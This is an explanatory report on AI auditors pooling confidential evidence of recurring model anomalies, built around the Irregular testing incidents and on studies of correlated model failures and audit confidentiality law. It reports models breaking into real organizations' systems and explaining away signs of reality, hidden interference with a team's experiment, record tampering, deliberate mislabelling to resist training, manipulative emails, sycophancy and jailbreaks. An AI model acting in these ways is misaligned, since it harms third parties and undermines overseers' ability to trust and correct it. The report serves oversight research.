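# Confidential information sharing between AI auditors about recurring model anomalies

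## Why would AI auditors need to compare what they find at different clients?

An AI auditor is an outside firm or institute that tests or assesses an AI developer's models or practices and has access that the public lacks, such as access to a model before its release. Some auditors call themselves evaluators. Their clients are the developers, who compete with one another and expect auditors to keep what they see confidential. Auditors look for anomalies, which are unexpected model behaviors, or unexpected failures in a test or safeguard, that may matter for safety. An anomaly is recurring if it turns up at more than one client, in the same form or from the same cause. A fault that appears at four developers probably has a common source and isn't just a quirk of one model, but someone has to see all four to notice the pattern.

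Proposals for letting auditors pool such evidence draw on cybersecurity, aviation and drug safety, where competitors have long reported faults to a common body. Pooling became a practical question in AI in the summer of 2026 because of a fault at a single testing firm.

### One testing firm, four developers

The firm is Irregular, an Israeli start-up that runs cybersecurity tests on unreleased models for several of the largest developers. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated company network. The model runs without the public product's filters because the developers want to measure what it could do in an attacker's hands. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the test machines had a live connection, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity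 evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one scenario, the fictional target company also had the same name as a real domain. In a small number of runs, models went onto the internet and entered the systems of real organizations.

The incidents occurred over about half a year. Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January 2026 and its next ones from April, Google's three cases date from May, and Meta's date from early July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places the incidents in May, which doesn't match Anthropic's or Meta's dates.

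Nobody caught the intrusions as they happened. They were discovered after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach on 21 July, in which its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Irregular had no part in that breach, on which OpenAI has worked with Hugging Face directly. The news prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents across six of 141,006 runs. It told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also got out, and mentioned related incidents at other developers in the same test environment (OpenAI, 2026).

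The public learned of these incidents through separate disclosures. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted Meta's case as the third of its kind in recent weeks. Meta described the episode as similar to those at other companies, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

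Two days after Meta's announcement, a reporter asked Irregular whether there were more cases. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the three known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. The spokesperson gave the ongoing investigation as the reason and did not mention confidentiality.

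At least one more client was affected. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) had listed Google among Irregular's customers on 11 August, but Google did not confirm its three incidents until 18 September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. That was seven weeks after Anthropic's post. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular then acknowledged that the Gemini cases came from the same security issues as the others, and said it had notified all the relevant labs in late July.

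### What one auditor could see, and what several could not

A client found the fault before Irregular did, even though Irregular was about as well placed to find a recurring anomaly as an auditor can be. It had built the environment, it ran the tests, and four affected developers were its clients. Irregular's mid-August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, explained that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, and in logs that are full of suspicious activity by design. This is a fair description of a hard monitoring problem, but in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that such monitoring was essentially the job the firm was supposed to be doing.

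An auditor can therefore have all the evidence of a pattern without noticing it. Irregular's position did speed things up once somebody had raised the alarm, and OpenAI heard within two days of Anthropic's message.

Irregular also had its own reasons to say little. The fault lay partly in its own environment, and none of the companies involved would tell Martin whether they faced lawsuits or had heard from the police. Irregular was not relying on its duty of confidentiality, so releasing auditors from that duty would not have produced an answer on 7 August. This matters for the design of any exchange, because an auditor that shares findings across clients will sometimes have to share its own mistakes.

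Comparing the incidents also changed how they were understood. For weeks the press had reported a string of separate breakouts by different companies' models. Once it was clear that Irregular was behind all of them, much of the apparent pattern turned out to be what Constantin calls "a story about supplier management". Auditors who pool evidence should expect this fairly often, because when four developers use the same test, a fault in the test can at first look like the same defect in four models.

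How far the pattern shrank is still disputed. Irregular wrote that the trouble came from a single scenario and that the public disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", but Anthropic said its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared root cause does not make a single incident. The companies also disagree about the models' behavior. Irregular saw nothing notable in any model's behavior, and Google does not count its cases as misalignment, as Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports. Anthropic at first took a similar view, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure, but withdrew it in September after a longer study. It now finds two faults in its own models: they tend to explain away evidence that the internet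 they had reached was real, and they are ready to risk harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

If the other three developers' models have the same two faults, the Irregular affair involves two recurring anomalies, one in the test environment and one in the models, and fixing the environment has resolved only the first. Finding out would require comparing transcripts from all four companies, and no one has published such a comparison.

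If each of the four developers had hired a different auditor, nobody would have seen the pattern. Anthropic's six cases in 141,006 runs come to about 1 in 23,500. Irregular says that its testing before a release involves at least thousands of simulations, so 5,000 runs per auditor will serve as an illustration. At Anthropic's rate, each auditor would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one case and a 2% chance of seeing at least two. If the four auditors pooled their 20,000 runs, the chance of at least two cases would rise to about 21%. This calculation is rough because it assumes that auditors recognize every case they see and treats runs as independent, although four of Anthropic's six cases came from the same scenario. Still, most of the auditors would probably have found nothing, and any who found something would have had only one odd run.

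Something close to this happened that July. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, started a cybersecurity test of its own on 25 July, with internet access deliberately switched on. On 28 July its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and it shut the test down. The institute counted 19 events in which models had acted outside the exercise, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. At the end of July, two auditors each had evidence that models in hacking exercises were acting on real systems beyond the exercise. Neither developer's first account mentions any contact between the two auditors.

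An exchange between auditors would have had only about one day in which to prevent anything, because Irregular heard from Anthropic on 27 July and the institute stopped its test a day later. It could have helped more with diagnosis. Irregular's models had reached the internet by accident, after being told it was unavailable, while the institute's models were openly given access, with no explicit instructions on how they could use it. Only someone with both sets of results could have seen that similar behavior appeared under such different conditions, which makes a misconfigured environment a less complete explanation and gives more reason to examine the models themselves.

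### Who audits frontier AI, and on what terms

"Auditing" currently covers a wide range of work. At one end, commercial testers such as Irregular run their own exercises on a developer's unreleased model. The typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read transcripts closely, let alone compare them with another client's.

Government institutes, by contrast, see several developers' models over a long period and do not depend on those developers for fees. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested OpenAI's systems. OpenAI describes UK AISI's attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse as a continuing collaboration rather than one tied to a particular launch.

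Some auditors run no tests themselves. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with them. Because repeating that work would have been expensive, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks and recommend improvements. The assessors had no independent evidence to compare with OpenAI's.

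The widest access on record came out of the Irregular affair. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation organization, to investigate Anthropic's incidents. METR may read transcripts from well outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. But the investigation covers only Anthropic's part of the affair, not the corresponding records from OpenAI, Meta and Google, so even an auditor with this much access is limited to one client's records.

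In each of these arrangements the developer decides what the auditor sees, and what the auditor may repeat is limited by a contract or an agreement, as well as by the auditor's professional duty of secrecy. Since the summer the developers have been rewriting their terms separately. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners who run its unreleased models without safeguards, which they must meet before they start. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees on the scope of a test and how a partner should notify it of an incident. It has also promised to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other labs to discuss common practice.

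The number of engagements that give auditors this kind of access is about to grow, and the number of auditors may grow too. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company is to set up. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls function. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they are working, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no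 new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

It had no deadlines at first, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

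The published commitments set a deadline for hiring auditors but don't name any. They also don't say whether the six companies will hire six different auditors or share one or two. If several companies hire the same firm, it will see any pattern that runs across them, as Irregular did, but its errors will affect all of them at once. With a separate auditor for each company, an auditor's errors will affect only one client, but patterns across companies will go unseen. The accord's reporting line doesn't solve this, because each auditor reports to a committee of one company's board. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but Mascellino's account mentions no such arrangement for the auditors.

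### What auditors could tell one another

Auditors can share information without handing over files. They can pass on at least five kinds of information, which differ greatly in how much they reveal. The table lists them from least to most revealing, with examples from the Irregular case.

| What the auditor shares | What it would look like in the Irregular case | What it gives away about the client |
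|---|---|---|
| A test method | Before every run, check each route to the internet, and check that invented company names match no real domain | Nothing |
| An anomaly type | Models in hacking exercises have acted on real systems and treated them as part of the exercise | That some developer, somewhere, had the problem |
| A de-identified finding | The same, with the month, the number of runs and the seriousness of the harm, but no names | Perhaps the client's identity, if few developers fit the details |
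| A named finding | A Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May | The client, the model and the event |
| A raw transcript | The full record of a run, with the instructions, the model's written reasoning and every action | All of that, plus the developer's prompts and possibly data from the organization that the model entered |

Test methods should be the easiest information for auditors to share because they expose no client, although they may expose an auditor's know-how to its competitors. Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cybersecurity tests safely, and on 4 August OpenAI was looking forward to contributing to it. On 3 November the paper still had no publication date, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Client secrecy is unlikely to explain all of the delay, since writing up a method takes time and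 a busy testing firm has little commercial reason to hurry.

Auditors can share a type of anomaly much faster, since it can be described in a sentence. OpenAI's public report about Hugging Face helped Anthropic in roughly this way. The report described a different failure in a different environment, but Anthropic still found its own incidents within a day of starting to look. The details mattered less than the hint that such a thing could happen. An auditor could send such a hint to every other auditor without naming anyone, and the recipients would know what to search their logs for.

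Removing names from a finding may not hide the client when the field is small. Irregular's August account was nearly de-identified, since it named no developer and referred to "a few of our customers" and "a handful of cases". But Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already come forward, and Globes had reported that Google was a customer too, so the vagueness gave Google limited cover. Auditors also have to make sure that a finding is still true once the names are removed. Irregular's account was misleading because it said the post was timed "to follow public comments from all relevant customers", which implied that every affected client had spoken. Google had not, and Irregular later said it had notified all the relevant labs before publishing.

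Named findings, or something close to them, did pass between clients in this case. OpenAI knew by 4 August that Irregular had found related incidents at other developers. In its account, OpenAI did not state whether Irregular had named those developers. Naming them may not have made much difference, since there are so few developers in the market.

Transcripts are the hardest material to share, but some questions can't be answered without them. Anthropic at first withheld most of its own to protect the organizations that its models had entered, and promised one lightly redacted example. Its change of mind between July and September shows what a summary can leave out. In July it took the models' written reasoning largely at face value, and reported that they believed they were in a simulation because they had said so. In the later study, its researchers reran a model from chosen points in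 the record, altered the evidence in front of it, and watched whether its actions changed. Making it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real changed its behavior very little until the evidence became unambiguous. If Anthropic had sent other auditors a two-line summary in July, they would have received the wrong diagnosis.

A search can also miss cases even when the record is complete. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the January incident came to light only in August, while staff were assembling files for METR. The company then screened about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. It found no other case as serious. Few auditors could run a search this large for one client, and none could run it for a competitor's client without that client's help. Irregular proposes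 in its list of lessons that organizations should agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before an incident, because the days after one are a bad time to negotiate.

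## Do models from different developers fail in the same ways, and what does pooling reveal?

Models from different developers sometimes fail in the same ways, but this depends heavily on the kind of fault. On exam-style questions, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. Misbehavior is less uniform. Some faults appear in almost every model that researchers test, and others in only one. Auditors who pool reports will have to distinguish widespread faults from those limited to one model, and work out why a fault recurs.

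### Why a fault would recur

Models from different developers can share a fault because their training data overlaps, one model descends from another, their training methods are similar, or their developers rely on the same outside tool or test. Each cause should leave a different pattern in pooled reports.

If overlapping training data caused a fault, many unrelated developers would report it, all in the same subject matter, and it would persist when an auditor changed the test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) has a possible example. When several of the 15 models it tested got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared training text could explain that, but a tempting wrong option would have the same effect.

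Models can also share failures more directly, when one is derived from another. A developer may build on someone else's base model or train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. Auditors would then see nearly identical failures in a few related models and nothing similar elsewhere. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong, which is consistent with Meta having built one on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of such questions, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking those two. Pooled audit findings could expose undisclosed links in the same way, which some developers would not want.

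Similar training methods should produce the same kind of behavior with different details. For instance, if developers reward models for passing automatic checks, models can learn to pass them without doing the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026 counts hard-coded answers to programming tasks as "cheating", whether or not the model meant to deceive. Such a fault would probably come and go between model versions as developers adjusted their training. Similar training is also the hardest of the four causes to confirm from outside, because auditors seldom know how two developers' methods compare.

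A faulty tool or test, as in the Irregular affair, would produce reports from models with little else in common, and those reports would start when auditors adopted it and stop when they fixed it. Faulty scoring software can also produce misleading reports. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, first graded answers with a program that handled wordy models badly and misjudged the accuracy of one of them by 26 percentage points. The way a test is run can also create patterns. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern in a single model's errors across questions when it drew each answer independently, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples.

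Auditors can separate these causes only if their reports record the model version, what the developer built it on, the test and the date. Even then, they may not be able to tell which cause is responsible. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models misjudged the same quantities in the same direction, and listed similar training text, the way the questions were written and mistakes in the answer key as possible reasons. An audit of the key flagged 5.5% of the items, but removing them changed the average error per item by only 5.3%. The key was therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the other two reasons remained possible.

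### Shared mistakes on test questions

The largest comparison is still by Kim and colleagues, who examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models on the 71-model leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

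Having the same developer explained only a little of this, raising agreement by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. Accuracy mattered at least as much on the smaller leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On the larger leaderboard, the difference was 5 points. Most of these models are now old, but if the trend has held, better models will share more of their mistakes.

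Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why picking a model from another family buys so little independence. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. If one model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims and another a share p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

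p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly accept the same case 4% of the time. Using one method of reading models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Those correlations would raise the joint rate to 9.8% and 8.2%, respectively. The joint rates they measured were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second method, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

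This affects auditors because they use models to screen transcripts. Two auditors whose screening models come from different developers may still overlook the same anomaly, and pooling their reports won't reveal a case that neither reported.

Comparing models two at a time also understates how often they all fail together. Chen gave mathematics problems with open-ended answers to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. That is 17 of 330 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. But Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine the joint rate, however many problems one uses. This is a reason for auditors to use a common pool rather than share information between two firms at a time.

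Auditors also can't tell how many independent observations they have by counting developers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models wrote by checking how well their responses to the same prompts compressed together. Pairs that wrote more alike shared more wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was a modest −0.22.

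### Shared misbehavior is patchier

Wrong answers are an imperfect guide to misbehavior, which researchers have to provoke and then recognize. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong. Claude generally did worse against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The two best models in the scheming tests were o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, one from each company. Anthropic's tests found that models from both companies shared a fault. Every tested model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

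The exercise did not compare the models on equal terms, and OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from it. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude the exact prompts that its testers had developed against particular OpenAI models. Claude did well, as one would expect when the attacks were designed for other models.

A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran identical scenarios on models from six developers, with 20 runs per model. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that its team intends to run anyway. Each of the twelve models interfered without permission but told the team in at least 2 of its 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did in 200 runs between them. Whether this anomaly recurs across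 models therefore depends on how narrowly auditors define it, because all twelve models showed "unauthorized interference" but "covert sabotage" occurred almost entirely in one.

The other scenarios divided the models differently. When a company founder asked for help covering up a suspicious payment, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In another scenario, models were asked to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and were told that a truthful label would train such refusals away. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 did so in 1% to 14%. Lynch and colleagues caution that they chose transcripts about subjects that matter to Claude, and that other models might give wrong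 labels on other subjects.

Models from the same developer can differ as much as models from different developers. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five developers in 35 simulated office jobs, with 875 runs per model. Each job presented the model with a threat to its goals and an opportunity to act badly. The rate of misaligned behavior ranged from 0.2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no two models had the same profile of weaknesses. Among OpenAI's models, the rate ranged from 4.2% to 18.5%.

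In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between models running rival vending-machine businesses. They found false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion in all 20 simulations. The share of emails with such content ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across the 13 models, but the averages for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all between 11% and 15%. The spread among one developer's models was over four times the spread between developers. Some models sent only a couple of dozen emails, so their individual rates are uncertain. Even so, a pooled report that named only the developer would lose most of this variation.

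Models can also share a weakness but differ greatly in how bad it is. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), robustness was the lowest-scoring category for 14 of 24 models, including the top three, although overall pass rates ranged from 90% to below 50%.

All of these comparisons used models that outsiders could access, whereas auditors often see models before release. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the assessor METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But METR let the companies redact or anonymize their information and tried not to invite comparisons between them. The public record therefore contains little information about how often unreleased models share a fault.

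### How much pooling helps

Most of these studies deliberately provoked behavior that is common enough to show up in a few dozen runs, but auditors may be looking for something much rarer. Even if the ten models that never hid their interference all had the same true rate, 200 runs without a case would be compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 67.

Suppose instead that an anomaly occurs once in 2,000 runs at every client, that each auditor makes 1,000 runs on a different client's model, and that three cases are enough to prompt an investigation. If the expected count is λ, the chance of seeing three or more cases is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2). A lone auditor expects 0.5 cases and has about a 1.4% chance of seeing at least three. If six auditors work separately, the chance that at least one of them reaches three is about 8%. If they pool their runs, they expect three cases and have about a 58%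 chance of reaching that number. Ten auditors who pool their runs expect five cases and have about an 87.5% chance of seeing at least three.

The benefit of pooling depends on how rare the anomaly is. The table gives the chance of seeing three or more cases when each auditor makes 1,000 runs.

| How often the anomaly occurs | One auditor | Six auditors pooled | Ten auditors pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
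| 1 in 100 runs | 99.7% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 500 runs | 32% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 runs | 1.4% | 58% | 87.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 0.02% | 2.3% | 8% |

These figures depend on three assumptions, any of which could be false: the anomaly is equally common at every client, runs are independent, and all auditors count the same thing.

Unequal rates don't change the pooled total much, but they change how to interpret it. If the fault exists at only one of six clients and occurs there once in 333 runs, the expected total is again three cases, and the chance of finding at least three is still 58%. But that client's own auditor has the same chance without pooling. To show that the anomaly recurs across clients, auditors have to count affected clients as well as cases. If all six clients have a rate of 1 in 2,000, the auditors have about a 44% chance of finding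 the anomaly at three or more clients.

Runs are not independent when one cause produces several cases. In the vending-machine simulations, receiving a dishonest or manipulative email multiplied the odds of replying in kind by 1.65. Suppose a badly written scenario always produces cases in threes and the overall rate stays at 1 in 2,000. A lone auditor's chance of seeing three or more cases then rises from 1.4% to about 15%, even though all three cases come from a single problem.

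The common definition may be the hardest assumption to meet. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards exist for AI incidents. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found programs that shared an underlying fault but failed on different inputs, so their failures looked more varied than they were. Agreeing on definitions doesn't remove the problem. When Li and colleagues had AI judges from different model families apply identical instructions, any two judges agreed on only about three quarters of the emails that had been flagged. If auditors recognize three in four cases as the same anomaly, the chance for six auditors falls from 58% to 39%, or to 19% if they recognize half.

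Double counting, by contrast, makes a fault look more widespread than it is. Suppose the fault occurs in only one developer's model, at a rate of 1 in 500, and two of the six auditors test that model. On average, each will find two cases, and there is about a 75% chance that both will find at least one. If both do and their reports leave out the developer's name, the pooled data will appear to show the fault at two developers.

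The same case can also enter the pool twice. METR drew on its own tests, information from the companies, and published documents, and one incident could easily appear in more than one of these. If every case were counted twice, two real cases would be enough to reach the threshold of three. For an anomaly with an expected count of 0.5, the chance of an alarm would then be 9% instead of 1.4%. Near-copies of a model cause a milder version of this problem, since findings from two descendants of one base model are not fully independent. Someone in the exchange therefore has to know which model and which run each report concerns, even if the other auditors don't.

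Pooling adds little when a fault is so frequent that every auditor finds it alone. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that its testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. An auditor who finds one hardly needs a shared database to confirm the problem, but could still learn from a colleague's short message that other developers have it too. In contrast, the intrusions in Irregular's tests were so rare that even ten auditors with 1,000 runs each would probably have missed the pattern.

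When a fault is unique to one developer's models, other auditors' runs add no cases of it. That absence can still help with diagnosis if those auditors report how many runs they made. If the fault occurred once in 2,000 runs across all developers' models, five other auditors with 5,000 runs between them would have only about an 8% chance of finding no cases.

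## What does an auditor's duty of confidentiality allow?

An auditor can usually use skills it gained at one client when working for another. It generally needs a client's permission to share specific information, which may include even the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Removing the client's name often doesn't change this. The contract is the main constraint for most AI auditors, so developers and auditors could allow far more sharing by writing different contracts.

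### What the contract forbids

Developers who give outsiders non-public access usually do so through custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Irregular's contracts with its four affected clients are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular complied with them when it told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers.

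A non-disclosure agreement generally requires the auditor not to disclose the client's confidential information and to use it only for the engagement. The first duty stops auditors from telling one another what they found. The second can also stop a single auditor from comparing one client's transcripts with another's, even if nothing leaves the firm. An auditor with several affected clients may therefore need permission to look for a pattern across their data, as well as to report one.

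A client can waive either promise, but only for its own information. An auditor that starts asking for waivers after an incident will find its clients worried about lawsuits and the press. Suppose four clients' models have the same fault, and each client has a 30% chance of agreeing to share, independently of the others. At least two must agree before the auditor can show anyone that the fault recurs, and the chance of that is only about 35%.

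Contracts can also leave it unclear whether a test result is the client's information or the auditor's. The client supplies the model, but the auditor writes the test and produces the transcript. Irregular could presumably describe its own faulty environment without anyone's permission. The behavior of Claude or Gemini in that environment is harder to classify, and a contract that defines confidential information only as "what the client provides" doesn't settle the question.

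Auditors can owe a client confidentiality even if they haven't signed a confidentiality agreement. In *Wagenheim v. Alexander Grant & Co* (1983), the Ohio Court of Appeals found that every contract between an accountant and a client implies a general duty of secrecy, and that the relationship does not end merely because the accountant has finished a particular job. A court could well take the same view of an AI auditor.

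An auditor can work for competing companies without breaching its duty of confidentiality. Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* discusses a 1999 English case, Bolkiah v KPMG, in which Lord Millett distinguished auditors from solicitors. Large accountancy firms commonly audit companies that compete with one another, and their clients are presumed to accept this. The firms must still keep each client's information from the others.

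### Professional codes and accreditation standards

Accountants have had competing clients for much longer than AI auditors have, and their codes are strict even about anonymized data. Under the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, 2026), members may not disclose confidential client information without the client's specific consent, even in a benchmarking study that names no client. The consent should specify what kind of information the accountant may disclose, to what type of third party, and for what use.

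Under the code, accountants may use general expertise, including knowledge of common industry practices, to advise a new client, unless someone could trace the information to a particular client. Even a client's name can be confidential if disclosing it would reveal something else about the client. For example, if an accountant handles only bankruptcies, naming a client reveals that the client was involved in one. Similarly, if an AI auditor only investigates incidents, naming a client reveals that the client had an incident to investigate.

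One exception in the code is a useful precedent. Reviewers authorized by the AICPA or a state body may examine an accountant's client files without the clients' consent, but they must keep what they see confidential. Accountants at competing firms have therefore already accepted that a professional body may see their clients' secrets. However, these reviews are meant to check the accountant's work, not to find patterns across clients.

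Many accountancy bodies outside the United States base their rules on the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). Section 114 of the code, which the board has revised to deal with technology, covers confidentiality. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) explains that confidential information now means anything that is not publicly available, in any form. With limited exceptions, accountants may not disclose or use it, even internally, and the restriction still applies if the information later becomes public. An auditor under this code could not freely discuss an anomaly just because a newspaper had reported it.

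Client consent is one of the exceptions, and the revision clarified it. IFAC's *Technology Working Group Final Phase 2 Report* had warned that readers might take the older wording to prohibit training an AI system on client data, anonymized or not, even if the client agreed. The working group saw a public benefit in such uses with client consent. Under the revised section, a client can authorize the use of its information for research or benchmarking. The accountant should consider telling the client who would do the work and whether anyone could identify the client from the result. The accountant still needs consent to use de-identified information, though de-identification helps in obtaining it.

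ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems, requires them to treat nearly everything they obtain or create during an audit as confidential, which removes the doubt about who owns a test result. They need written consent before they give a third party information about a particular client. The standard has no express rule on pooling de-identified information from several clients. A certifier could argue that a total drawn from ten clients is not about any particular client, but the argument weakens when readers can guess who the clients are. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems and leaves these general confidentiality rules in place.

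None of this binds most of the organizations that test frontier models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) names METR, Apollo Research and Irregular as outside evaluators of particular capabilities and safeguards, work that is neither accountancy nor the certification of management systems. Government institutes have their own secrecy rules and agreements. If a large accounting firm became an external auditor under the White House accord, its professional code would still apply, and it could have stricter duties than a start-up doing the same job for a competitor of its client.

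Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program for AI auditors and standardized terms of engagement, which could remove this difference. But if accreditors copied the accountants' rule unchanged, it would be harder for auditors to pool information, because those who now need only a favorable contract would also need specific consent under the code.

### Can a fault be a trade secret?

Trade-secret law applies to auditors whatever their profession. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and EU Directive 2016/943 have similar tests, protecting information that is secret, has economic value because it is secret, and has an owner who has taken reasonable steps to protect it. If an auditor breaks a duty of secrecy by disclosing or using a trade secret, the owner can seek an injunction and damages. A US court can award additional damages of up to twice that amount if the breach was willful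 and malicious.

The reasonable-steps test gives developers a legal reason to insist on strict terms. A developer that lets its auditor pass findings to people with no duty of secrecy may lose protection for those findings. The risk is much smaller if everyone who receives them has signed a confidentiality agreement, which is a reason to prefer a closed exchange to an open database.

It is less clear whether the mere existence of a fault can be a trade secret. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the basis for most American states' trade secret laws, trade secrets can include negative knowledge, such as the results of expensive research showing that a process does not work. For example, a developer might spend months finding out that a certain way of rewarding a model teaches it to hide its errors, and a rival who learned this would save that time.

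That argument is stronger for the cause of the fault, and the work that went into finding it, than for the bare fact that a model misbehaves. Developers often want to keep that fact quiet mainly to avoid embarrassment, which is a weak basis for a trade secret, although a rival's sales staff could profit from knowing it. The developer's claim also weakens once the model is on the market, because both laws generally allow people to discover secrets by testing a product they have lawfully obtained, and a fault that any user can reproduce is hardly secret.

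A developer's trade secret claim is stronger for an unreleased model, which only the developer and its auditors can test. Even so, an auditor would probably not disclose a trade secret by reporting only that models in hacking exercises had acted on real systems. The developer's unpublished prompts or training methods could be trade secrets, and a transcript may contain both.

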